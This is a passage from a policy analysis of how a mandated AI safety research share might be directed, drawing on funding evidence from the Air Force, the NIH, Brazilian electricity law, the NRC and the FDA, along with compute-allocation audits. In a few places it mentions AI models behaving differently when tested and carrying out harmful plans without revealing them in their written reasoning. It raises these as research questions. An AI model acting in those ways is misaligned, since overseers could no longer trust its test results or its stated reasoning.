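The Air Force and NIH comparisons concern who sets the topic. *Incentives and Creativity*, by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011), examines how much freedom scientists have once they are funded. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, appoints scientists for five years at a time, lets them change course, and tolerates early failure. NIH grants are shorter, pay for a described project, and are hard to renew if that project fails. Manso's earlier theory predicts that people explore more when a funder tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success.

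The study compared changes in output over time between 73 HHMI investigators appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. It gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI appointees. HHMI appointment raised the number of publications by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. It also raised the number of papers that were cited less than any the scientist had published before appointment by 35%, roughly in line with the increase in total output.

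This kind of matching accounts for differences that appear in a scientist's record, such as past citations, and for any constant gap in talent. It can't account for what the HHMI committee knew that the record didn't show. If the committee was good at spotting people on the verge of a breakthrough, some of the 96% would have happened without HHMI. An appointment also brings money and prestige as well as freedom, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. Both groups were exceptional scientists, so the result is a weak guide to how an average researcher would use the same freedom.

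### The NIH's retreat from targeted calls

In 2025 the NIH began to give up most of its targeted calls, which could have become a large natural experiment. Ginexi, a former NIH programme officer with 22 years at the agency, gives a critical account of the change in the essay *Who Decides What Science Gets Done?* In April 2025 the health department told staff that it expected every institute to halve its funding notices within a year. From May, each institute could submit only five targeted notices for approval. By September a reform group was moving the agency towards broad announcements under which scientists can propose any project within an institute's mission. Ginexi counts 83% fewer notices in 2025 than in recent years, and 205 forecast calls that had passed their promised dates by early 2026.

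These figures count notices. No results from the research itself are known yet, and grants made under the new rules will take years to produce papers that can be compared.

The change also won't show clearly how scientists' freedom affects their output. Until 2025, a panel of outside experts had to approve the idea for every call by a recorded vote in a public meeting. Ginexi reports that the health department must now approve an idea before the panel sees it, which can take six months or longer. A new strategy requires all awards to match the administration's priorities, and political appointees approve a list of "Highlighted Topics" that has replaced many of the calls. If output changes, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was fewer targeted calls or more political control. Under a mandated safety share, a regulator could similarly announce that researchers may propose whatever they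 like and still direct the work through its approvals.

Ginexi argues that targeted calls have a benefit that publication counts don't measure. A specially convened panel could judge proposals on a rare disease against one another. Without such a call, the proposals go to a general panel and compete with cancer and heart research. A small field can end up with no funding this way, even if its best proposals are good. Thomas Insel gave similar reasons for using targeted calls when he directed the NIH's mental health institute. He said they could support risky work that ordinary peer review might reject and open up neglected fields.

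### Why the studies disagree

"Directed" meant different things in these programmes. The Air Force specified the product it wanted, including which paint it should replace. In its calls, the NIH names a problem, such as new technology for studying the microbes in the human body, and leaves the question and the method to the applicants. Many NIH calls would count as fairly open by the Air Force's standards. The HHMI study shows the value of time and of permission to fail, but it does not compare directed with undirected work, because both HHMI investigators and ordinary NIH grantees choose their own topics. Some agencies also mix the approaches. The energy research agency ARPA-E, for example, runs open calls but gives its programme directors wide discretion.

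The findings fit together better when ordered by how tightly the funder defines the work. At the Air Force, very tight specifications did badly, and looser ones within the same programme did better. At the NIH, calls for proposals that named only a problem did at least as well as open competition. The comparison between agencies is rough because the Air Force recipients were firms and the NIH recipients were mostly university scientists.

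The studies also measure different things. Myers counts papers, so a paper on a neglected disease counts the same as one in a crowded field. If a targeted call is meant to fill a gap, producing as many papers as investigator-initiated research is already a success. Howell and colleagues measure what happened to the firm and usually cannot link a later contract to the technology in the original proposal. A specified project that proved a coating would never work would count as a failure, even if it saved the Air Force money.

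Directed research has also worked well in the right conditions. During the Second World War, the US government funded medical research through contracts that let it control the goals, because it needed particular military problems solved quickly. Ginexi credits that programme with advances in penicillin production and blood banking. The government was the customer and could tell when a problem was solved. The Air Force's trouble in 2018 was partly that officials did not know what firms could offer.

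A funder that directs money to one problem should expect much of the benefit to appear elsewhere, which in medicine is usually welcome. According to Myers's lecture slides, a 2019 study by Azoulay, Danielle Li and two colleagues found that $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.3 more industry patents, and that half of the patents from extra funding were for diseases other than the intended one.

### Would the same hold for AI safety?

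Under a mandated share, benefits outside safety could be a problem. The Air Force wanted "dual-use" technology, which firms can sell to the military and to ordinary customers. In AI safety, a project that serves two purposes often also advances AI capabilities. If a regulator judged an open competition by patents and venture investment, a better method for making AI agents finish long tasks would score very well, while a proof that a popular safety test doesn't work would score nothing. These measures made open awards look good at the Air Force, but here they would reward the product research that a mandate is supposed to displace.

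*How to get Better Innovation by Opening up R&D Procurement*, Howell and colleagues' plain-language summary of their study in Microeconomic Insights, attributes the open awards' success partly to the prospect of much larger contracts. A firm with an open award could tell investors that the military was interested, which helped it raise money and gave it a reason to invest. Most safety research offers no such prospect. If a university team finds that models behave differently during tests, every developer and the public can use the finding without paying the team. Some safety work does have customers, such as software that monitors AI agents inside a company. An open call would probably attract plenty of that work and too little of the research that has no customers.

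A model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which Myers sets out in his slides, shows why. Scientists divide their time between a technology that sells today and an alternative that will sell only if demand changes, with probability p. With probability v, another scientist improves on the work before the second period and takes the later profit. Success multiplies the quality of a technology by g. A success is then worth:

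- to the scientist, in today's technology: g + (1 − v)(1 − p)g
- to the scientist, in the alternative: (1 − v)pg
- to society, in today's technology: the scientist's value plus v(1 − p)g²
- to society, in the alternative: the scientist's value plus vpg²

The extra terms reflect the benefit to society, but not to the scientist, when a rival builds on the work. With invented values of p = 0.2, v = 0.5 and g = 1.5, success in today's technology is worth 14 times as much to the scientist as success in the alternative, but only 8 times as much to society. If more competition raises v to 0.8, the ratio is 29 for the scientist and about 7.6 for society. Researchers who choose freely will therefore neglect the alternative, and more so in a competitive field.

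Safety research without a customer is an alternative of this kind. It might become valuable to its owner after a serious accident or a new law, but by then competitors may have overtaken it. The model supports SBTC's point about military technology that only the Air Force would fund, and it gives regulators a good reason to reserve part of a safety share for named problems. The slides also list forces that work against the neglect. Some scientists hold unusual beliefs about what will matter, and others stay in an unfashionable field because switching is difficult. That difficulty also makes it expensive to direct research.

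The Air Force mainly struggled because it didn't know what was possible. An AI regulator would have this problem to a greater degree, because it sees less of a new model than the developer's staff do. A test it ordered might arrive on time but target a weakness that the next model no longer has. This part of the Air Force evidence applies well to AI regulation because it depends on how much the funder knows, not on whether there is a market.

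Myers's estimate of switching costs is harder to apply to AI research. Biomedical scientists are tied to their subjects partly by equipment that often costs more than $100,000 per item. AI researchers in different subfields mostly use the same chips and models, so switching may be easier for them, though no comparable estimate is known. But a 25% share would require many more people to switch than an NIH call does. The fourfold figure is at least a reason to doubt that a law could move a quarter of a company's research to new questions within a year and get good work from the start. AI agents like those in Chen and colleagues' study might ease the shortage, since they have no careers to protect and can start on any topic for the price of the compute, but only on problems that people can already measure.

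The HHMI result bears on how often developers should have to account for their quota. A developer that must fill a quota every year, and show that it did, has good reason to choose projects that are sure to finish. If the HHMI effect is even partly real, annual accounting would prevent some of the best results. A regulator could instead let developers commit compute to a research team for several years and judge the team at the end, but it would risk finding out late that the work was useless.

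The evidence favours wording a call for proposals somewhere between the Air Force's two extremes. A regulator could ask for research on "whether models behave differently when they are being tested" and leave the method open, much as an NIH call does. A narrower call would require knowledge that the regulator is unlikely to have. A wider one, such as "anything that makes models safer", would let developers propose work they were going to do anyway, and they would have more reason to do so than most NIH applicants had.

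## What happens when the developer chooses the projects?

If a law fixes only the size of the safety share, developers choose the projects. Companies already choose their own safety projects, but they also decide how much safety research to do. Their record gives some idea of what they would do with a compulsory share.

### What a developer knows

Developers see a new model first, and they know how they trained it. Anthropic argues that effective safety research requires close contact with frontier AI systems, and an episode at OpenAI supports this. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read that text for signs of deception. If training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the text may become less revealing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on their safety practices, OpenAI's staff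 found that they had accidentally trained some released models this way to a limited extent. They corrected the training process and found no clear evidence of damage. An outside scientist could hardly have proposed that project, because the company's training process was private.

Companies can also change direction quickly. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would stop trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and instead look for partial methods that help with specific problems. It cited rapid AI progress and interpretability's mixed record. A university group with a three-year grant for the older approach might have had to finish the grant first.

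The leading companies have capable staff as well. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers from five AI companies and six American universities. Company papers on generative AI averaged 78 citations, and university papers averaged 22. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities. Citations partly reflect a company's fame and its access to well-known models, so the gap in skill is probably smaller than the gap in citations.

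But only a few companies have this kind of record. The Future of Life Institute counted publications on technical safety that bear on extreme risks, from 2023 to the end of May 2026. It found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 9 from Meta, 4 from Alibaba, and none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. The argument that the developer knows best is much weaker for a company that has never published safety research. Such a company would know its own models, but it might be no better than a regulator at picking a project.

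### What companies study when they are free to choose

The most detailed classification comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024:

- human feedback, meaning better ways to use people's judgements in training: 31 papers
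- interpretability: 19
- robustness, or good behaviour on unusual and hostile inputs: 10
- tests for dangerous capabilities: 9
- tendencies to seek power: 3
- honesty: 3
- safety by design, for example systems with formal proofs about their behaviour: 2
- unlearning, which removes dangerous abilities from a model: 2
- model organisms, which are deliberately flawed models that researchers build to test safety methods on: 1
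- safety when several AI systems interact: 0
- control, which limits the harm a model can do even if it acts against its developer's intentions: 0

The largest category is also very useful commercially. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful. Delaney and colleagues consider three incentives for a company to do safety research: its reputation, regulation, and how useful the results are for its products. Human feedback also helps a company's reputation, since it stops chatbots from insulting customers. Ideas further from practical use in the same category, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, currently benefit companies less.

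Commercial incentives may not explain the whole pattern, because researchers outside the companies neglect many of the same subjects. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 survey, used a language model to classify every paper that three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019. It found 2,328 safety papers. The two sets of categories match only roughly:

| Subject | Company papers, 2022–2024 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
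|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (at conferences, alignment training and scalable oversight) | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness (at conferences, including red-teaming, or deliberate attacks on a model) | 13% | 25% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% | 2% |
| Interacting AI systems | 0% | 2% |
| Model organisms | 1% | 0.2% |
| Control | 0% | 0.4% |

Companies put relatively more effort into human feedback, which helps their products, and into tests for dangerous capabilities, which they need before a release. But almost nobody submitted work on control or model organisms to these conferences, so a law that let academics choose the projects instead of developers might leave the same gaps. The comparison is limited because the conference data exclude preprints and blog posts, where much safety work appears, and because company researchers co-wrote some of the conference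 papers, including 107 with Google DeepMind staff.

Delaney and colleagues also forecast that three neglected subjects (model organisms, interacting AI systems and safety by design) would progress slowly without outside money, because companies had little reason to take them up. The forecast now looks too pessimistic for model organisms. By 2026, Anthropic's fellowship for outside researchers listed model organisms as a topic, and mentors from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were offering to supervise work on them.

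Strauss and colleagues used a much wider definition of safety and found a different gap. They searched for papers about high-risk uses and effects of AI already on the market, such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. After adjusting for each institution's share of the authors, they found such topics in only 4% of the companies' papers on generative AI and 6% of the universities'. None of the papers covered addiction to AI systems or people's emotional relationships with them.

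The overall difference between companies and universities is small, but they focus on different topics. Relative to their total output, companies published about twice as much as universities on hallucinations and other inaccuracies, and less than half as much on medical settings and on misinformation. Inaccuracy annoys paying customers, while a study of how a chatbot spreads false claims mostly creates legal and political trouble for the company that runs it. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts speculative catastrophes ahead of present harms. A reader who thinks those catastrophes are likely might consider the companies' focus sensible. The study searched for keywords in titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some papers.

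### How far can published papers be trusted?

Published papers are an imperfect guide to what a company works on, because companies keep some research private. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, January 2026) estimated safety's share of research output at three companies from the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. Anthropic's share appeared to be falling and OpenAI's rising. Readers pointed out that the count had left out a separate Anthropic site for alignment research, and that DeepMind publishes much science unrelated to its chatbots. One commenter objected that companies publish little of their work on making frontier models more capable, so nobody can calculate safety's share from public documents. Finke agreed that the analysis needed a new version.

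Delaney and colleagues' count has a similar weakness. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's (2024) post *IAPS*, the interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy wrote that the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers. If so, the field's true share was above 24%.

Compute is a better measure of priorities, but companies have released very little data on it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimate for one week. Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. If research took around 70% of all compute in July too, safety work's 6% of research compute was about 4% of the total.

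On that estimate, a floor of 5% of all compute would require Anthropic to devote only slightly more to safety than it already does, while a 25% floor would require about six times as much. At 25%, the company would quickly run out of projects that its safety staff had already planned. But the estimate covers a single week and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and check such figures.

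### Sponsors and their questions in health research

Health researchers have spent much longer studying how commercial sponsors affect the choice of research questions. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri et al., 2018) reviewed 36 studies. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that industry tends to favour questions about products and processes it can sell. Seven used internal company documents to describe how industries had steered whole fields towards topics that supported their legal and political positions.

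The sugar industry is a good example. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda of the National Institute of Dental Research's 1971 National Caries Program* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) examines the industry's internal papers. By the 1960s the industry could not deny that sugar damages teeth. It paid for research on enzymes that break up plaque and on a vaccine against tooth decay, and avoided the question of how to get people to eat less sugar. It also sent a report on research priorities to the government's dental institute, which included 78% of it in the first call for proposals under a new national programme.

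These sponsors influenced the outcome by choosing the question, so they didn't need to falsify any results. An AI developer could similarly fund excellent work on making its models refuse dangerous requests, and none on whether a model of that kind is safe to release at all. The parallel isn't exact, since many people at AI companies took their jobs because they worry about the technology, and some companies publish findings that make their own models look bad. But an auditor who checks only whether each study is sound would miss bias in the choice of questions.

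### Why someone has to sort the work

Under a quota, a developer benefits whenever a project it already wanted to do counts as safety research. Unless someone separates safety work from capability work, the mandate will change how companies label their projects more than it changes the work itself.

The amount of capability spillover also affects how large a share the government can sensibly require. In Gan's model, a regulator loses little by committing to a fixed share before it knows how well safety research works, provided the research does not also advance capabilities. If it does, the regulator needs to know how large the spillover is before it can tell how much it will lose.

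### The publication rule

The AI Futures Project would avoid most of the sorting by requiring companies to publish the results of everything they run on their safety compute, starting when the floor is still about 5%. Companies would also have to publish the code, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for permission to withhold more in a particular case. The auditors would see the full records and have instructions to make sure any progress on capabilities becomes public. The government would adjust these rules before it raised the floor.

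The idea is that a company gains much less from a discovery it has to share. Suppose a developer can use a block of its safety compute in one of two ways. It can study a real safety problem, which is worth 6 to the company because it prevents embarrassing incidents, or it can develop a cheaper training method and describe it as safety work. If the method stays secret, it saves the company 10 and wins another 20 in business from its rivals. The method is then worth 30, so the company will choose it over the safety problem.

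If the company has to publish, its rivals adopt the method too, and the company loses the 20 it would have gained from having the method to itself. Competition also forces it to pass on perhaps half of the saving to customers. That leaves 5, so the safety study is now the better choice.

These numbers are invented, and the rule fails with some others. If the safety study were worth only 4 to the company, it would still develop the training method, and publishing the method would give it to every competitor. That would be a bad result for a policy partly meant to slow the field down. The AI Futures Project argues that a company doing capability research under the rule would pay for all the compute but share the benefit. But under a quota, the company cannot use those chips for secret product research, so it is choosing between a published training method and a published safety study. Even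 a small private benefit from the method may be enough for the company to choose it.

The rule does make enforcement easier, because an auditor can check whether a company has published a result much more easily than whether the work was really about safety. Publication also brings in many more reviewers, including engineers at rival companies, who would recognise ordinary product research and have good reason to complain about it.

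Requiring a company to publish its code may make the research less realistic. The company will hesitate to use its best production code and newest algorithms in safety experiments. It might study an older or simplified model instead, and the findings might not apply to the model it is about to release. The developer would then lose much of its main advantage. Exceptions to the requirement can restore realism, but each one also restores some secrecy, so the auditors would in effect decide how closely safety research may resemble the real product.

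Publication would also influence which projects developers choose. Delaney and colleagues note that interpretability research is fairly harmless to publish, while some robustness research would show attackers how to defeat a model's defences. This would give a developer under the rule another reason to prefer interpretability, which already makes up about a quarter or more of company safety papers.

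The AI Futures Project is unsure about the details and describes a rival scheme as competitive with its own. Under that scheme, companies could keep their work private. Auditors would confirm that the compute was going to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from using any capability insights in its frontier models. The government would then adjust the floor based on that estimate. This allows realistic research, but it requires the judgement that the publication rule is meant to avoid.

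### Audited disclosures

In November 2026, members of the same group set out a way to measure how companies use all their compute. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every plan to slow AI development needs such measurements. Once auditors have verified the measurements, a company that moves compute away from capability research can prove it to its competitors and the public.

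Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the procedure. A company logs every job on its chips, with details such as who ran it, on which chips and for how long. People and AI systems then classify the jobs. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor verifies them. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) show what a disclosure might look like before and after a company moves compute away from capabilities. The figures are illustrations:

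| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Systems that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Each disclosure would also include an estimate of its error rate, a list of discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of about 30 projects outside the capability category. The company would draw these projects at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

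The random sample matters most for the question of who directs research. It would show outsiders what a developer does with its safety compute, including work it never publishes, which no count of papers can do. It would also be fairly good at exposing mislabelled projects. If a fraction f of the compute in the category belongs to projects that should not be there, the chance that at least one of them appears among 30 independent draws is:

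1 − (1 − f)³⁰

For f = 10% this is 96%, and for f = 5% it is 79%. For f = 1% it is 26%, but a company that reported every two weeks would almost certainly have to describe such a project at some point in the year. Readers would still have to recognise the project from a short description. Small projects would rarely appear, so readers would learn little from the sample about theoretical work that needs hardly any compute.

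Because companies could misreport their figures, Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to carry legal liability. They suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California already requires, and later move them into financial reports.

This system measures capability research better than it measures safety research. Dean and Larsen count a job as capability work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, defend this kind of strictness. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let real capability research go uncounted. They point out that the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does, and that the reason to accept a more complicated one is to leave companies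 room for safety work and serving customers.

A strict definition makes sense for a cap on capability research. If a regulator used it for a minimum safety share, most research on human feedback, the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' survey, would probably no longer count. Developers would have to find projects with almost no commercial value. That might be an improvement, because companies neglect such projects when they choose freely. But the definition would also exclude some of the safety research most likely to be used in products. The remaining category would still include more than safety research, because Westover and Sheffield's definition also leaves some narrow product development out of the capability total.

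Measurements of compute use may also be too imprecise to enforce a 5% floor for safety. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to game the figures. If they mean 6% of all compute, the error would be larger than the entire 4% that the example gives to non-capability research. A regulator could still use such a measurement to enforce a cap on capability research.

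### Brazil's compulsory research

Brazilian law has required electricity companies to pay for research for more than two decades, and it lets them choose many of the projects. *Lei nº 9.991, de 24 de julho de 2000* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2000) requires electricity distributors to spend at least 0.5% of their net operating revenue each year on research and at least another 0.5% on energy efficiency. Companies that generate or transmit electricity must also contribute, except for some generators that use only renewable sources or cogeneration.

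The companies direct less than half of the research money. As amended, the law sends 40% to the national science fund, 40% to projects that follow the rules of the electricity regulator, ANEEL, and 20% to the energy ministry for planning studies. A distributor that pays the minimum therefore chooses projects worth about 0.2% of its revenue. Companies have wide freedom to pick the subjects of these projects, and ANEEL decides afterwards whether the spending counts. The regulator has also issued calls for projects on specific problems, including energy storage in 2016 and electric transport in 2018.

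*Evaluating R&D Program of the Brazilian Electricity Sector through Industrial Property Indicators* puts the programme's total spending at around 4.5 billion reais on more than 6,000 projects, an average of at most 750,000 reais each. Companies appear to obey the law. A sample of 32 distributors met the 0.5% minimum, and the state-owned ones generally spent more than the private ones.

It is much less clear whether the research was any good. A study of 440 listed Brazilian companies between 2011 and 2015 found signs that investors value reported research spending less when a regulator enforces it. They may regard compulsory research as closer to a tax than an investment. This is not direct evidence of the research's scientific value, but it suggests that investors did not expect the projects to earn much.

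Over time, the government has tried to get more out of the companies' part. *PROPDI*, an entry in the International Energy Agency's policy database, describes a revision of the rules that admits innovations closer to the market and adds measures of impact. The federal audit court (TCU) examined the programme against criteria that included a 2021 resolution in which the national energy council set research priorities. Also in 2021, Law 14,120 diverted some of the uncommitted research money to hold down electricity bills. A government might similarly divert money from an AI safety share if developers were slow to spend it.

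Brazil's government writes a different arrangement into its contracts with oil companies. For highly productive fields, a company must spend 1% of the field's gross revenue on research. Under the original terms, it could spend up to half of this in its own facilities, and the rest had to go to universities and institutes accredited by the oil regulator. The company still chose which of them to fund and for which projects. This guarantees outsiders a role in doing the research but leaves most of the choice with the company. Petrobras, the state-controlled oil company, has accounted for most of the money, so its preferences have greatly influenced which subjects Brazilian universities could study.

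For AI, Brazil's experience is most useful as evidence about compliance. A percentage of revenue is easy to audit, and companies will pay it. But electricity distributors have local monopolies and don't compete to invent better technology, so they have little reason to pass off secret product development as compulsory research. They are tempted instead to choose small, low-risk projects that ANEEL is sure to accept. AI developers would face that temptation too, and a much stronger one to choose research that helps their next model.

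## What happens when a regulator chooses the projects?

Brazil's electricity regulator judges research after the companies have chosen it. Some American regulators choose the research themselves and charge the regulated companies for it.

A regulator normally starts from a decision it has to make. It works out what it needs to know, then either pays a laboratory to find out or tells a company to do so. It then uses the answer in a rule, a licence or official guidance. For example, an AI regulator might have to decide whether to accept a developer's claim that a model's written reasoning would reveal any attempt at sabotage. It could commission a study of how often models carry out a harmful plan without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

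Paying for a study gives the regulator more control than asking a company for one, because a company has little reason to finish a study that could end sales of its own product. In 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a generic version of a 300 mg antidepressant based on tests at 150 mg. Patients complained that it didn't work. The FDA asked the manufacturer in 2007 to test the larger dose, and the company started a trial but abandoned it in 2011, citing trouble finding patients. The FDA had meanwhile commissioned its own study of 24 volunteers. In 2012 it announced that the generic was not equivalent to the original, and the product left the market.

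### Nuclear safety research

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors and has its own research office. Federal law (*42 USC 5845*) allows it to carry out or commission whatever research it considers necessary for licensing and regulation, and requires other federal agencies to provide research services at cost. In 2022 the office had 203 full-time staff and, according to the NRC, a research budget of about $85 million. Most of the money comes from the industry. In its 2024 budget request, the NRC planned to recover $823.9 million, about 85% of the agency's costs, from fees on licence holders and applicants, leaving $151 million to taxpayers.

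The offices that license and inspect plants help set the research office's priorities by sending it "user need requests", so someone in the agency is waiting for each answer. This avoids much of the Air Force's trouble with narrowly specified topics, because a licensing office can specify a topic from what it needs to decide, without having to know what firms could invent. The NRC also shifts money during the year as contractors make progress, plants report new operating experience, or the requesting offices change their minds.

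One of the clearest uses of the results concerns reactor vessels. Years of neutron bombardment make their steel brittle, and a brittle vessel could crack if cold water flooded it in an emergency while it was still under pressure. In 1985 the NRC set a limit on embrittlement that some plants were likely to reach before they were due to close. From the late 1990s, the research office and its contractors modelled such accidents at three plants and found that a crack through the vessel wall was much less likely than the NRC had assumed. In 2010 the NRC adopted an alternative rule, with looser limits for plants that examine their vessels more thoroughly.

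In another project, researchers at Argonne National Laboratory found that the metal tubes around uranium fuel absorb hydrogen in normal use, which makes them more likely to break up after an accident that drains the cooling water. The existing limit did not account for this. NRC staff sent the commissioners a stricter rule in 2016, but the commissioners left it undecided for years. Unlike the finding that became a rule, which saved the industry money, this one would have cost it money. Two cases are too few to prove a bias, and the staff had checked that existing plants had enough margin to operate safely in the meantime. But a regulator can choose good research and still fail to act on it, and a mandated safety share would not change that.

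The industry takes part in the research because it owns the reactors, the used fuel and the operating records. The NRC lists commercial entities among its research partners. The most important is the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities fund. The institute helped supply used fuel for the Argonne tests and worked with the NRC to write the agency's main method for assessing fire risk. According to a transcript published by the NRC, one of the institute's directors also sat on an outside panel at a commissioners' meeting, along with Energy Department officials and a university researcher. The NRC could not do this research well without the industry's material, and an AI regulator would similarly depend on developers for access to their models.

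An outside body, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviews the whole programme but doesn't pick projects. Its *Review and Evaluation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Safety Research Program* (2014) considered, among other things, whether the agency's needs justified the research. A committee member explained in an NRC transcript that the committee does this review because the commissioners instructed it to in 1997. A review that depends on an agency's own instruction is easy to drop, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reduce the committee's functions to the minimum that the law requires.

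### Generic-drug research

The FDA runs a smaller programme funded by user fees from companies that make generic drugs. The fees began in late 2012 and came to about $580 million in 2023. The FDA spends roughly $20 million a year of this money on outside research contracts and grants.

A company that wants to sell a generic drug must show that the drug works like the original. For most tablets, a blood test on a few dozen volunteers is enough. For a skin cream or an inhaler, the amount of drug in the blood reveals little about how much reached the skin or lungs, so companies have often had to run large trials in patients. In much of its research, the FDA looks for cheaper tests that are just as reliable.

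The FDA and the industry negotiate a new fee agreement every five years, and Congress then writes the fees into law. The agreement commits the FDA to hold a public workshop each year, where companies and academics suggest research topics. The FDA then sets and publishes its priorities. An industry working group can also ask for regular meetings with the head of the research office. Companies can therefore influence the priorities in several ways, but the FDA makes the final choice.

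Acyclovir cream, a cold sore treatment, is an example of how the FDA uses the results. With FDA money, an Austrian research institute placed very thin tubes in the skin of 20 volunteers to measure how much of the drug got there. The measurements correctly showed that the original cream matched itself and distinguished it from a differently made cream. Other FDA-funded teams developed laboratory tests of the cream's structure and how fast it releases the drug. In 2016 the FDA published draft guidance that lets a company rely on laboratory tests instead of a trial in patients if its cream is close enough to the original in composition and structure.

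The companies that pay for this research benefit from most of it, because each accepted laboratory test saves them a trial. Patients also benefit, because they get cheaper medicines sooner. Since these interests are close, the industry's influence over the topics probably does little damage. The study that led to the antidepressant's removal from the market is a harder test of the FDA's independence, but the agency commissioned it before the fee programme began. It therefore doesn't show that the FDA would use the industry's money for research the industry doesn't want.

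An AI safety share would also have to fund research on questions that developers don't welcome. If a regulator consulted developers every year, as the FDA consults generic-drug companies, they would mostly suggest quick tests that could shorten the wait before a release, and rarely research that might delay one.

### What the British and American institutes could take on

Britain and the United States each have a public body that tests frontier models and employs people who could judge research proposals, but the two bodies have very different resources.

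Britain's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, priority access to public supercomputers, and access to leading models before release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's recruits, who came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. The institute also funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project.

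The American body began as the AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has good access on paper, with testing agreements that cover Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The director hired in April 2026 was out within days, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in.

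| Body | Money per year | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| NRC research office (2022) | about $85 million | mostly licence fees |
| FDA generic-drug research, outside awards | about $20 million | generic-drug companies |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million | taxpayers |
| CAISSI | $10 million | taxpayers |

Congress has been slow to change this. A House committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would authorise $20 million a year for the American centre. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire, saying nobody yet knew the right number.

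Pay makes it hard to recruit researchers in both countries. The British institute's job advertisements in 2025 offered researchers between about £65,000 and £145,000, and the standard American federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000. Frontier developers often pay experienced researchers several times as much. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026), an annotated review of OpenAI's proposals for federal regulation, argues that even with $100 million a year, the American centre's main constraint would be the cost of scarce experts rather than computing power. The special hiring rules that OpenAI recommends would let the centre recruit faster but would not close the pay gap.

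Testing is also becoming more expensive. The British institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, because a model may do much better when it can use more compute. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive."

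A mandated share would be much larger than these budgets. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, a requirement to devote at least 5% of its compute to safety would come to about $890 million a year, more than ten times the NRC's research budget. The NRC has one research employee for roughly every $420,000. At that ratio, an agency would need about 2,100 people to direct Anthropic's share alone, while the American centre's $10 million would support about 24. The comparison is crude, since an AI experiment can use a lot of compute but need only one person to oversee it. But even if AI research needed a tenth as many staff per dollar, the agency would need twice as many people for this one developer as the British institute has technical staff.

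ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* is more optimistic about the government's skill. It proposes that federal examiners test models and inspect developers' safety practices, perhaps with the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory, and it expects the volume of work to become a problem before competence does. But those examiners would check developers against a published standard. Choosing research is harder because there is no known right answer to check against, and even experts have predicted poorly which AI ideas will work.

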